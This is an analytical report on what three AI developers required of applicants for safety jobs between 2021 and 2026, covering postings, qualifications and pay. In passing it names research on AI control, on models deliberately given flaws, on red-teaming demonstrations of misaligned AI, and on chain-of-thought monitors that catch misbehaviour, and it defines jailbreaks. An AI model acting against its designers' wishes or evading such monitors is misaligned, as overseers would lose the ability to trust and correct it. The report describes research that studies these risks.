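# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked of AI safety applicants, 2021 to 2026

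## What can a safety job posting tell us?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are three of the leading AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco and make the assistants Claude and ChatGPT, respectively. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London and makes Gemini. It was called DeepMind until 2023. Each product runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. All three companies employ people in technical AI safety, the research and engineering that aims to stop such models from causing harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not want.

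The companies advertise safety jobs in postings, each of which lists the duties and qualifications for one job. Some teams have also written hiring guides, which explain more informally whom they want and how to apply. These documents are the main public evidence of the skills the companies look for in safety staff. They are fairly good evidence of what a company asked for, but much weaker evidence of whom it hired.

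### Teams and job titles

Most of the jobs belong to one of four kinds of team. An alignment team tries to get models to do what people intend. In its hiring guide of May 2022, DeepMind gave its Alignment Team the task of avoiding cases where an AI system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, in a copy from January 2026, lists narrower topics. One is AI control, or methods for keeping a system harmless even in unfamiliar or adversarial conditions. Another is stress-testing, where researchers deliberately build a flaw into a model to study how such flaws arise.

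In its job posting *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic described its approach as mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out which algorithms a neural network has learned by studying its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts).

Evaluation teams measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team does part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, the team tracks and predicts the newest models' capabilities and propensity for misalignment, and sets targets for protection against the most severe threats. Safeguards teams then build the protection, such as a filter that catches requests for help with a weapon, or a system that notices when many accounts are probing for the same weakness. OpenAI does much of this work in its Safety Systems organisation. One job there, *Researcher,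 Safety & Privacy*, involves designing ways to detect harmful use without exposing users' private data.

The boundaries between teams are loose, so the duties in a posting are a better guide to the job than the team's name. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) covers alignment, interpretability, control and evaluation in a single team (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Anthropic's alignment posting lists safeguards research and pre-release assessments among its topics.

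Job titles are also less informative than they look. A research scientist chooses research questions, leads projects and publishes. A research engineer builds and runs experiments and the software behind them, and often helps choose the questions. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists both designing scientific experiments and keeping the computing cluster reliable for big jobs. A software engineer builds and maintains systems that researchers or products depend on, and safety teams hire them too, as OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* (2026) shows. DeepMind's 2022 guide placed research engineers between the other two in research experience and software skill, and called the boundaries blurry. Google DeepMind's 2026 posting, titled "Research Engineer", offers openings as research scientists and software engineers, depending on the applicant's background.

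The title "member of technical staff" can cover both researchers and engineers. Anthropic gave it to all its research and engineering hires because large models had broken down the old division of labour, according to a July 2025 copy of its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to Business Insider's *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* (2026). But Anthropic still distinguished between the two in recruitment. It found that its candidates clustered at two extremes of research and engineering experience, designed its interviews to match, and told engineers to apply as engineers because they would do better that way. So the word "engineer" in a posting may be a better guide to the interview than to the job.

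### The technical vocabulary

An imaginary project introduces most of the technical terms in the postings. Suppose a team wants a model to admit when it does not know something.

The researcher starts in Python, the programming language used for most machine learning. She writes a short script that asks the model a thousand questions and counts the confident wrong answers. To change the model, she needs PyTorch, a Python library for building and training neural networks. With one PyTorch command, she can calculate how a small change in each of the model's billions of parameters would affect its error. The calculation runs on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that performs many simple operations at once. Google makes its own chip for this purpose, the TPU.

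A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, and a common type of GPU holds 80. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter. The team therefore uses distributed training, in which many processors or machines train one model and exchange results. Kubernetes is software that manages programs across many machines. If the researcher submits 200 versions of her experiment overnight, Kubernetes assigns them to machines and can restart the ones that crash.

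Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here perhaps 5,000 questions with sample answers, some of which are "I don't know". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. If the raters prefer an honest "I'm not sure" to a confident made-up answer, the first model should become more likely to express uncertainty. Both methods are part of post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text.

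Finally, the researcher opens a pull request to add the thousand questions to the team's standard tests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before accepting it. A reviewer might notice that her script counts blank answers as honest.

### Sorting the qualifications

The lines of a posting sort into required qualifications, which an applicant must have, preferred ones, which would help, and waived ones, which the company says an applicant can do without. Here is an invented example:

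In an illustrative posting for a Research Engineer, Model Honesty, the engineer would design tests of whether the company's models admit uncertainty, and review colleagues' pull requests. Applicants may be a good fit if they have three years' experience of programming in Python, have fine-tuned a language model and care about the effects of AI on society. Strong candidates may also have experience of distributed training or a published paper in machine learning. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but they don't need a PhD or previous work in AI safety.

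Python and fine-tuning go under required, distributed training and the paper under preferred, and the PhD and previous safety work under waived. "Care about the effects of AI" is also in the required list, but no CV can prove it, so it probably matters at interview, if at all. The education line is a requirement that allows an alternative, and it is consistent with waiving the PhD, since someone can hold a bachelor's degree without one. Reviewing pull requests appears only among the duties. We can reasonably infer that the job needs experience with shared code, but that inference belongs in a separate column from what the company wrote. The posting doesn't mention mathematics, but that doesn't make it a waived qualification, because the company may have taken it for granted or may not care.

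Google DeepMind's 2026 posting is the easiest to sort because it lists "minimum" and "preferred" qualifications separately. The minimum qualifications are a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development or machine learning, and some experience working with research teams. Experience training large models, for instance by fine-tuning or RLHF, is only preferred.

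Anthropic's alignment posting has the same three lists as the invented one, under nearly the same headings. However, "You may be a good fit if" is softer than "you must", and the posting lists "100% of the skills needed to perform the job" among the things candidates need not have. The January 2026 copy also waives "formal certifications or education credentials", but a few lines later it requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. These two lines are consistent only if experience can replace the degree. Most likely, the team wrote the first line and the company added the second as standard text.

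OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, in a copy from November 2026, is much less informative because it doesn't mark any qualification as essential or optional. Its one list, under the words "You might thrive in this role if you", contains a PhD or equivalent research experience, strong engineering skills with large-scale systems, and being a team player. The cautious reading is that OpenAI asked for all of them and ranked none. A company can also waive a requirement within an ordinary line of a posting. In *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI wants people eager to work on the problem "even if your prior work was outside safety or alignment".

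A sincere waiver of a job requirement can still make little difference, though few postings say so as openly as DeepMind's 2022 guide. It told would-be research scientists that they did not need a PhD if they showed comparable research skill, but added in brackets that the team did not expect to see such candidates in practice.

### Old text under new dates

Companies usually take a posting down once they fill the job, so many old postings survive only as copies in archives and on job boards, sometimes saved years after publication. One job board still held DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* in September 2025, without a publication date. The posting is almost certainly from 2022. It names Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from that year, as the kind of model the team works on, and in the May 2022 guide, the Scalable Alignment Team was recruiting for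 this exact role. If readers dated the posting by the saved copy, they would mistake Google DeepMind's 2022 requirements for its 2025 ones.

Dates on job boards can also mislead. One board dates Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) to 6 March 2026, and another dates Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) to 30 June, but the same advertisement was already online in January. Its lists of required, preferred and waived qualifications match, word for word, those in an April 2024 copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*.

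The three lists stayed the same while Anthropic rewrote the account of the team's research, changed the salary range and added the line about education. Perhaps the people editing the posting reread the lists and still agreed with them, or perhaps nobody looked. Unchanged wording is therefore poor evidence that a team's needs stayed the same. A change in wording is better evidence that they changed, because somebody had to make it, although it may have come from the legal department. Personnel departments write advertisements to attract applicants and to satisfy company rules and the law, as Workshift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* points out, and some of what they add has little to do with the work.

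### The advertisement and the person hired

Economists have tested how well advertisements match jobs in general, though not at AI companies. Daly, Groes and Jensen (2025), in *Skill demand versus skill use*, linked Danish private-sector advertisements from 2007 to 2017 to a survey in which 2,750 recently hired workers described their main tasks. When a worker named a main skill, the advertisement for their job had very likely mentioned it. But employers listed skills from six of nine categories on average, while most workers whose answers fitted any category named just one. About a tenth mainly used a type of skill that the advertisement had left out. If safety postings are similar, they indicate the range of skills in a job fairly well but are a poor guide to which one matters most.

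The gap between advertisement and hire is wider for degrees. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) followed 11,300 roles for which large American firms had dropped a degree requirement. The share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Hiring did not meaningfully change at 45% of the firms, and technology firms were over-represented in that group. Anthropic's degree waiver alone does not show that the company hires people without degrees. The waiver may still have an effect, and the company has published some figures on its own staff.

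Job postings also don't show how many people a company hires. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. They found that research of every kind made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in early March 2026, so safety research postings are a small sample.

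Some jobs are never advertised publicly. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's count of openings at the three companies, found seven research postings across OpenAI's ten named research teams and none from its alignment team. An outsider can't tell whether the teams were full, the company was recruiting privately, or it had shifted its attention to products.

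### Thin years and missing studies

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic study. It counts the skill labels on AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Of these postings, 645 came from AI companies, a group that also includes Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic accounted for 253 of them. Information security was the most common label at the companies, on 49% of postings, followed by software engineering on 39% and research on 37%. Only 17% had both the research and software engineering labels.

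Those figures are evidence that safety hiring at the labs isn't limited to researchers, but they lack detail. The job board assigns the labels, and only for the most important skills, so a posting that requires a PhD and one that waives it can both be labelled "research". *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering more than four million postings for AI-related professions from 2018 to 2023, but it examines skills in AI ethics and governance, not safety teams. Neither study separates what the three companies' safety teams required from what they preferred.

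That leaves individual documents, which are unevenly spread. The fewest are from 2021 and 2022, before Zurek's data begin, and several of the surviving DeepMind postings are undated. OpenAI's record also becomes sparser later. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings from OpenAI over the previous year and more from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's alignment role is the easiest to follow because dated copies of the same advertisement exist from April 2024 onwards.

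## What did OpenAI ask for, from the GPT-3 alignment team to 2026?

In every surviving posting for its alignment teams, OpenAI asked for people who could program and run machine learning experiments. It asked for more experience over the years, with the clearest increase in August 2024, three months after it closed its best-known safety team. It also asked for more safety knowledge at that time, but that increase did not last. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told applicants for one of its best-paid safety jobs that they needed no background in safety.

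### Seven people and GPT-3

In 2020, Paul Christiano ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning GPT-3, then the company's newest large language model. He wrote in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020) that the team had seven members and planned to hire one or two more over the following months. Customers were already using GPT-3 through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Christiano argued that alignment therefore mattered to OpenAI's income, because a model that tries to help the user is a better product than one that predicts the next word of internet text.

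Christiano put about 20% of the team's effort into applying basic alignment methods to the API. Another 60% went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate. For example, the team was training models to summarise more text than a human trainer had time to read, and used weaker models, each working on a shorter passage, to help oversee the stronger one. The last 20% was conceptual research on problems nobody knew how to oversee, along with experiments in which people debated each other. Christiano hoped ideas would move from conceptual research to prototypes and then into the product.

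Most team members did some of five tasks. They wrote and maintained the software for trying out new ways to train language models, which had to last six to twelve months even though nobody could predict what experiments it would be used for. They supervised training by finding out why a model was learning badly, preparing data and tuning hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses, such as how much each training step changes the model). They designed experiments. They built a system for handing out work to about 70 people who provided input to training. The system might take a passage from a book, collect several workers' answers to questions about it, run a language model on those answers and show the result to someone else to evaluate. They also helped decide what the team should do next.

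Christiano's post lists no qualifications and only links to separate applications for engineers and researchers. The closest thing to a stated standard is a reply to a reader who asked whether the engineering job suited strong engineers and mathematicians with no background in machine learning. The team said a machine learning background was "very helpful". Strong engineers who wanted to learn could also apply, but the team made "no promises" about how well it would handle their applications in that round, when it had one or two places to fill.

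### The gap in 2021 and 2022

No posting specifically for the alignment team seems to survive from either year. The closest is OpenAI's *Research Engineer* (2023), a company-wide advertisement that a job board dated 11 January 2023. It covered nine teams, including Alignment, which fine-tuned language models to do what users intended. The recent projects it lists for that team are book summarisation and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. The text probably dates from 2022, because it mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in January 2022, but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

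OpenAI required strong programming skills, experience working in large distributed systems and excitement about its approach to research. It listed thoughtfulness about the impacts of AI under "nice to have", along with experience writing high-performance implementations of deep learning algorithms. On paper, this is a much higher engineering bar than the one in the 2020 reply. However, OpenAI used the same list for a Scaling team that built the software for training on supercomputers, and an outsider can't tell how strictly the alignment team applied it.

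On 28 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research Engineer* posting still listed the same three requirements and two preferences, word for word, but no longer described the nine teams.

### Curiosity about alignment was enough in 2023

OpenAI's *AI Alignment*, the alignment team's advertisement for a research engineer, is undated. It describes three pillars of research: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI output, and training them to do alignment research themselves. Its example of the third is using language models to explain neurons in other language models. OpenAI published that work in May 2023 and folded the team into a new one in July, so the posting most likely dates from the spring or early summer of 2023.

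Only two of its six qualification lines were technical. They asked for "experience implementing ML algorithms", with PyTorch as the example, and the ability to build tools for displaying or collecting data, for instance in JavaScript or Python. The other four were about motivation and temperament. On safety, OpenAI wanted strong curiosity about aligning and understanding models, and a wish to keep powerful AI under human control. It didn't ask for a degree, a number of years of experience or any previous work on alignment.

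On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team's job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment to switch to it.

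The qualifications in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Superalignment* fit that invitation. The surviving copy is undated, but Business Insider's *Want to get a job at OpenAI?* (2023) described the same job and salary in August 2023. OpenAI kept all six qualifications from the earlier posting, lengthened the one about its mission, and added a seventh about wanting to use engineering skills to push the limits of language models.

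The duties changed more. OpenAI added five general ones, including writing fast, clean training code, analyzing experiments independently, and building interfaces for human workers to interact with the models. These resemble the tasks on Christiano's team three years earlier. Most of the others were specific research topics from the earlier posting. One was to study whether systems trained on easy problems could solve hard ones, which matters if people can only check the easy ones.

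Leike asked for more engineering skill than his own team's posting did. In a 2023 podcast interview, he told 80,000 Hours that applicants needed to be "really good at coding" and at machine learning. They also needed to be comfortable debugging large distributed systems, because a GPT-4 fine-tuning run is one. They didn't have to build them, since other people at OpenAI did that.

Leike didn't expect applicants to know much about safety, since they could learn what they needed about alignment after joining. Most of the people the team was trying to hire had never worked on alignment, and he thought that could be an advantage because they would bring a new perspective. He liked, for example, people from a science or engineering field who took six months to reimplement machine learning papers. He expected to make at least ten hires before the end of the year, so he had far more room for such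 people than Christiano had in 2020.

### Before and after Superalignment

In May 2024, ten months after the launch, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

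OpenAI's next posting, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, in a copy from 30 June 2024, is clearly an edited version of the Superalignment posting. OpenAI removed the word "superintelligence" and changed the title from "Research Engineer" to "Researcher". It also cut the duties from eleven to six, keeping the five general ones and one about new uses of language models in alignment research. The duties it cut covered specific topics, such as generalisation from easy to hard problems and the search for inputs that cause catastrophic outputs. All seven qualification lines have the same wording in both postings.

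The unchanged wording is slightly better evidence than usual of what the new managers wanted, because someone clearly went through the page and rewrote much of the rest. But it was most likely a quick edit to remove mentions of a team that no longer existed, so the evidence is still weak.

OpenAI made larger changes later that summer. Its *Research Engineer, Alignment* posting, which a job board dated 27 August 2024, has a new description of the team, new duties and a mostly new list of qualifications. The table compares the three lists, in shortened wording.

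| Subject of the line | Superalignment, 2023 | Alignment Science, June 2024 | Alignment, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Experience implementing ML algorithms (e.g. PyTorch) | Identical | Strong engineering skills, particularly in designing and optimising large-scale ML systems (e.g. PyTorch) |
| Alignment | Strong curiosity about aligning and understanding models | Identical | Deep understanding of the science behind alignment techniques |
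| Data tools | Can build display or collection interfaces (e.g. JavaScript, Python) | Identical | Same, with TypeScript in place of JavaScript |
| Research background | No line | No line | PhD or equivalent research experience |
| Ambition | Wants to push the frontier of language models | Identical | No line |
| Mission | Excited about safe AGI, agrees with OpenAI's charter | Identical | No line |
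| Purpose | Wants powerful AI to stay under human control | Identical | Wants to build trustworthy, safe and reliable models |
| Working style | Enjoys fast-paced, collaborative research | Identical | Identical, plus a line on being a team player |

The requirement on alignment knowledge changed the most. Leike had said newcomers could catch up on the subject after they joined, but a year later OpenAI was asking for deep understanding from the start. Someone who had answered the 2023 call to "make the switch" would have met the old requirement with curiosity alone, but would have struggled to meet the new one without months of reading or some research of their own.

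The engineering requirement in the August list was only partly new. Leike had already wanted people who could debug large distributed systems, though the earlier posting didn't mention it. The new wording also resembles OpenAI's company-wide posting, which gave "designing, implementing, and improving a massive-scale distributed machine learning system" as an example of solid engineering and then mentioned the science behind the algorithms. The August list may simply adapt the company's standard language for research engineers. It still gives PyTorch as the example, which is odd for the design of large systems, since a student can use PyTorch on a laptop. But designing such systems is a bigger demand than debugging them, and Leike had explicitly excused his team from building the infrastructure.

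OpenAI gave no reason for changing the list then. Perhaps the team had lost many of the people who could have taught newcomers, and so wanted colleagues who already knew the subject. On 26 August, the day before the date on the new posting, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left after Leike and Sutskever, including the cofounder John Schulman. The timing fits, but this explanation is a guess. The list may instead have become more academic because the August posting covered research scientists as well as engineers, despite its title. That explanation is weaker, because the alignment team's 2023 posting also covered both and had no such lines.

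The softer list was still online after the stricter one appeared. In November 2024, a job board still carried the older version of OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertisement. Either OpenAI was recruiting under both standards at once, or the board had not removed an expired advertisement.

### From building systems to working on models

OpenAI kept the August 2024 list for more than two years. A December 2024 copy of its *Research Engineer, Alignment* posting has the same text. By December 2025 the title had become *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment*. In a copy from 18 November 2026, the title is "Researcher", and the seven qualifications are the same, word for word.

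OpenAI added one sentence outside the list, saying the role especially suits someone who can start from an ambiguous question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build an evaluation or intervention, run the experiment and decide what the evidence supports. It also offered London as a possible location.

Other alignment postings changed more. OpenAI had rewritten its Alignment Science advertisement by 1 May 2026, the date of a copy on the job-search site Teal, titled *Researcher, Alignment Science*. The team now studied how to train models to understand what users ask for, act on it within safety limits, check their own work and report their failings honestly. One of its methods is the "confession", in which a model gives its answer and then reports what was wrong with it.

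The new version of OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* lists "strong hands-on experience training, evaluating, or debugging large ML models, especially LLMs" as its first qualification. The same line comes first in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), dated 12 May, and in an August copy of *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*. CoT is chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and the team studies when people or other models can rely on that text to catch misbehaviour. Since three teams with different subjects used the same line, it was probably a common standard for new alignment postings by mid-2026.

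Three hypothetical applicants illustrate the differences between OpenAI's 2023, 2024 and 2026 wordings. An applicant who had reimplemented a published algorithm on a small network at home would satisfy the 2023 wording. One who had redesigned a training program to run efficiently on 500 GPUs would have done the work OpenAI described in 2024. One who had spent a year finding out why a large language model invents sources, but had never worked on the underlying software, would fit the 2026 wording best.

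The 2026 wording requires experience with large models, but its "or" means that applicants can qualify by evaluating them without having trained one. It therefore isn't simply a stricter version of the earlier wording.

The rest of the Alignment Science list is more demanding than anything in the 2023 postings. OpenAI wanted excellent engineering skills in Python and a framework such as PyTorch, and experience of reinforcement learning, post-training, model evaluation or related empirical research. It also wanted mathematical rigour and people who "do not need close day-to-day handholding". That last requirement implies much less supervision than Leike's picture of a newcomer who catches up along the way.

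None of these three postings includes the line about building interfaces. That line made sense for teams that collected feedback from human workers, as Christiano's did. The newer teams may depend less on such workers, or OpenAI may now take the skill for granted.

The code written in these jobs is also used more widely than it used to be, so a bug could affect far more people. In 2020, most of the code that Christiano's staff wrote had two to four users, all on the team. The Alignment Oversight team now builds systems that monitor the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little human help). Its researchers have to make these systems work on real users' activity, in projects that typically last three to six months. The CoT Monitorability team's monitors check for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

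Not every team adopted the new sentence. In *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), which a job board dated to March, OpenAI asked for a strong background in engineering, quantitative reasoning and the research process.

### Four years of safety work, or none

OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation, which is separate from its alignment teams, has been much less consistent about asking for safety experience. In July 2025 it was setting up a group to study how future AI might come to pursue harmful goals. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2025) describes a senior job in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The researcher would build realistic demonstrations of an AI system going wrong, turn them into repeatable tests, and study why safeguards fail.

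For this job OpenAI wanted at least four years of experience in AI red-teaming, security research, adversarial machine learning or a related safety field. Because security research counted, applicants could meet this requirement without having worked on alignment. OpenAI also wanted a strong research record, comfort with "hacking on large-scale codebases", and people who were already thinking about the problems "night and day". A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* still listed the same requirements.

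In an October 2026 copy of its *Researcher, Safety Oversight* posting, OpenAI asked for at least four years of experience in AI safety, at least four years in research engineering, and proficiency in Python or a similar language. It used "AI safety" broadly, including fairness and bias among its examples. The job involves setting research directions and developing models that monitor other models for misuse and misalignment. Some of the text may be old, since the line about OpenAI's mission and charter is identical to the one in the Superalignment posting.

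The Agent Safety team, by contrast, did not require earlier safety work. The team trains AI agents to avoid harmful actions, partly by turning real incidents into training material. In a September 2026 copy of the team's posting, OpenAI welcomed people who had only recently come to see safety as important. It asked for proven strength in research engineering, machine learning engineering, quantitative research or applied model research, and the ability to carry an ambiguous project from start to finish.

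The Preparedness team was similarly open a month later, when it advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The work ranges from automated searches for misaligned behaviour to technical ways of checking whether developers are keeping to a future safety agreement. OpenAI asked for an "exceptional technical executor" with good strategic judgement, and treated previous work in machine learning research, alignment or verification as a bonus. This is surprising for a job that involves anticipating risks that don't exist yet. The team may have concluded that few people have relevant experience, and that a fast engineer with good judgement would learn the rest.

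All three of these autumn jobs had a salary range of $380,000 to $500,000, so the range evidently didn't depend on whether a job asked for four years in AI safety.

### What the jobs paid

Salary ranges roughly indicate how senior a role is and how hard a company expects to compete for people. The figures below are annual base pay and exclude equity, which OpenAI also offered and which can be worth a lot. Neither Christiano's post nor the copies of the two mid-2024 alignment postings include a range.

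| Role | Date | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research engineer | Probably spring or early summer 2023 | $200,000–$370,000 |
| Superalignment research engineer | August 2023 | $245,000–$450,000 |
| Collective Alignment research engineer | Early 2024 | $295,000–$440,000 |
| Alignment | Spring and December 2025 | $295,000–$440,000 |
| Misalignment Research | July 2025 | $380,000–$460,000 |
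| Misalignment Research | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Alignment | May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Alignment Science, Alignment Oversight, CoT Monitorability | June to August 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Agent Safety, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety, Safety Oversight | September and October 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Alignment | November 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 |

OpenAI first raised pay between the team's earlier posting, which gave a range of $200,000 to $370,000, and the Superalignment one. Both ends of the range rose by more than a fifth, but the qualifications hardly changed. OpenAI was apparently paying more for the same kind of person, which makes sense for a team that had just received a large share of the company's computing power and wanted to hire quickly.

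The next rise in pay also came before the stricter list of requirements. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Collective Alignment*, from early 2024, was for a team working on democratic input to AI. It had much the same general duties as the Superalignment job, and its salary range already started at $295,000. A spring 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Alignment* has the same range, so the demand for deep alignment knowledge doesn't seem to have raised pay.

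The lower salary limit for the Alignment job then fell to $250,000 in the May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Researcher* posting, with the same requirements as before. The new range looks like a standard band, since the rewritten Alignment Science posting used it and so did OpenAI's company-wide research engineer posting in November. The change therefore probably wasn't a judgement about alignment work. By November the range for the Alignment job was $295,000 to $500,000, still with the requirements listed in August 2024.

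The change in pay for Misalignment Research is harder to explain. When OpenAI advertised the role again in April 2026 (*Researcher, Misalignment Research*, 2026), the bottom of the pay range had dropped by $85,000 and the top by only $15,000. The job had also moved from New York to San Francisco, which isn't much cheaper to live in. OpenAI still called the role senior and asked for four years of experience, so the wider range doesn't seem to reflect a willingness to consider less experienced people.

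## What did Anthropic ask for, from 2021 to 2026?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have rewritten the requirements for its main alignment job between April 2024 and June 2026, although the job's title, research topics and pay all changed. OpenAI rewrote the requirements for its own main alignment job in August 2024. Anthropic's other safety teams asked for quite different experience, such as catching fraud or training models. The company made its firmest demand for distributed computing in a posting for a non-safety team, the one that trains its commercial models.

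### The pull-request test

*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a hiring guide by Anthropic engineer Andy Jones, is the earliest detailed account of the skills Anthropic wanted. Jones wrote that the major safety labs would want to interview anyone who could write "a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library". He meant anyone who could add a feature to such a library or fix a serious bug in it with a few weeks' work, or who could reach that level with a month or two of effort.

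He liked this test because it closely resembled his and his colleagues' daily work. Experiments on large models needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and someone good enough to change PyTorch was probably good enough to change Anthropic's code. Later that month Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, repeated the test to a mailing list for women in machine learning and added that "this is what all our research reduces to".

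An invented bug gives an idea of what the test demands. Suppose a user complains that a library function returns "infinity" when the right answer is about 1,001.3. The function calculates log(e^1000 + e^1001), the kind of sum that comes up when a model turns scores into probabilities. The answer is an ordinary number, but e^1000 has 435 digits, and the computer's usual number format can't hold anything longer than 309. The calculation therefore fails before the logarithm can make the number small again. An engineer can avoid this by taking out the larger exponent first and adding it back at the end:

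log(e^1000 + e^1001) = 1001 + log(e^−1 + 1) ≈ 1001.31

The formula is the easy part. She has to find the faulty function among thousands of files that other people wrote. Her fix has to work on several kinds of chip without slowing down the programs that already use the function. She has to write tests for it, and then the library's maintainers will criticise her code and probably ask for changes. If the numbers are spread across eight GPUs, the largest exponent across all eight also has to be found before their results can be combined, and one slow chip can delay the other seven.

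None of this requires much knowledge of how to make a model learn, which fits Jones's reply to a commenter. The commenter was surprised that Anthropic couldn't find engineers, because they had met so many at gatherings of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). Jones replied that part of the problem was a mismatch of skills, "not particularly ML, but numerical and distributed systems experience".

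He told another reader, a software developer who knew almost no machine learning, that people who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough of it in a few months of full-time work. People without that math would need longer, and it was harder to predict how long. Anthropic's early hiring was consistent with this advice. When Jones surveyed the backgrounds of 24 technical staff, he found nobody with a PhD in machine learning.

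Jones named only two hard requirements: being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. He counted numerical and distributed-systems experience as nice to have, along with thinking a lot about AI safety, being comfortable reading new research papers, and expertise in a scarce speciality such as security. Several of his colleagues had one or none of these optional traits. The post and the comment are compatible if a team needs some, but not all, of its members to have systems experience.

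For the second half of the test, Jones would say to people he met, "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future." They had to give a nuanced and well-thought-out answer to pass. He evidently expected engineers to have thought about the subject, though not to have studied the research on it.

Some readers found the test hard to apply to themselves. One pointed out that people need to know a library very well to find something worth adding, and suggested that safety engineers publish a couple of difficult practice problems instead. Another complained that "great" was vague, and that engineers could be great in ways the test would miss. Jones replied that he had kept the description broad on purpose. He and other engineers had tried to define great software engineering, and had concluded that much of it was tacit. That may well be true, but it gave little guidance to applicants who weren't sure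 they would pass.

The test was also one engineer's advice rather than a posted requirement. Jones said Anthropic was then advertising for security engineers, infrastructure engineers and research engineers, mainly because the people it liked called themselves that, but that it mostly wanted excellent all-round software engineers, ideally with deep experience of something the company lacked. Those 2021 advertisements don't seem to survive.

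### A different kind of engineer in 2023

The earliest safety posting that seems to survive is Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Trust & Safety*. It is probably from autumn 2023, since a job board listed it in September 2025 as about two years old. The engineer would build systems to catch customers using Anthropic's models in forbidden ways. Some would flag suspicious behaviour for an analyst to review, and others might act against it automatically.

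Anthropic asked for two to three years' experience as a data analyst, data scientist or software engineer, preferably in security, spam, fraud or abuse detection. Applicants needed a computing degree or comparable experience, good communication skills, and proficiency in Python, data analysis tools and SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. Anthropic preferred, but did not require, experience with machine learning libraries such as PyTorch and with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

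A fraud analyst with two years at a bank could have met all these requirements without being able to fix a bug in PyTorch, so Jones's test is a poor guide to this part of Anthropic's safety work. The job did not pay a junior salary, though. Its range of $300,000 to $450,000 started higher than the one Anthropic advertised for alignment research engineers the following spring.

By January 2026 Anthropic seems to have split the job in two. The *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role kept most of the same duties, in nearly the same words, but no longer included building machine learning models. Anthropic dropped SQL from the requirements and added TypeScript, a language used mainly for web applications. It also asked for five to ten or more years of software engineering experience, at least double what it had asked for in 2023. The advertised salary hardly changed, at $320,000 to $425,000.

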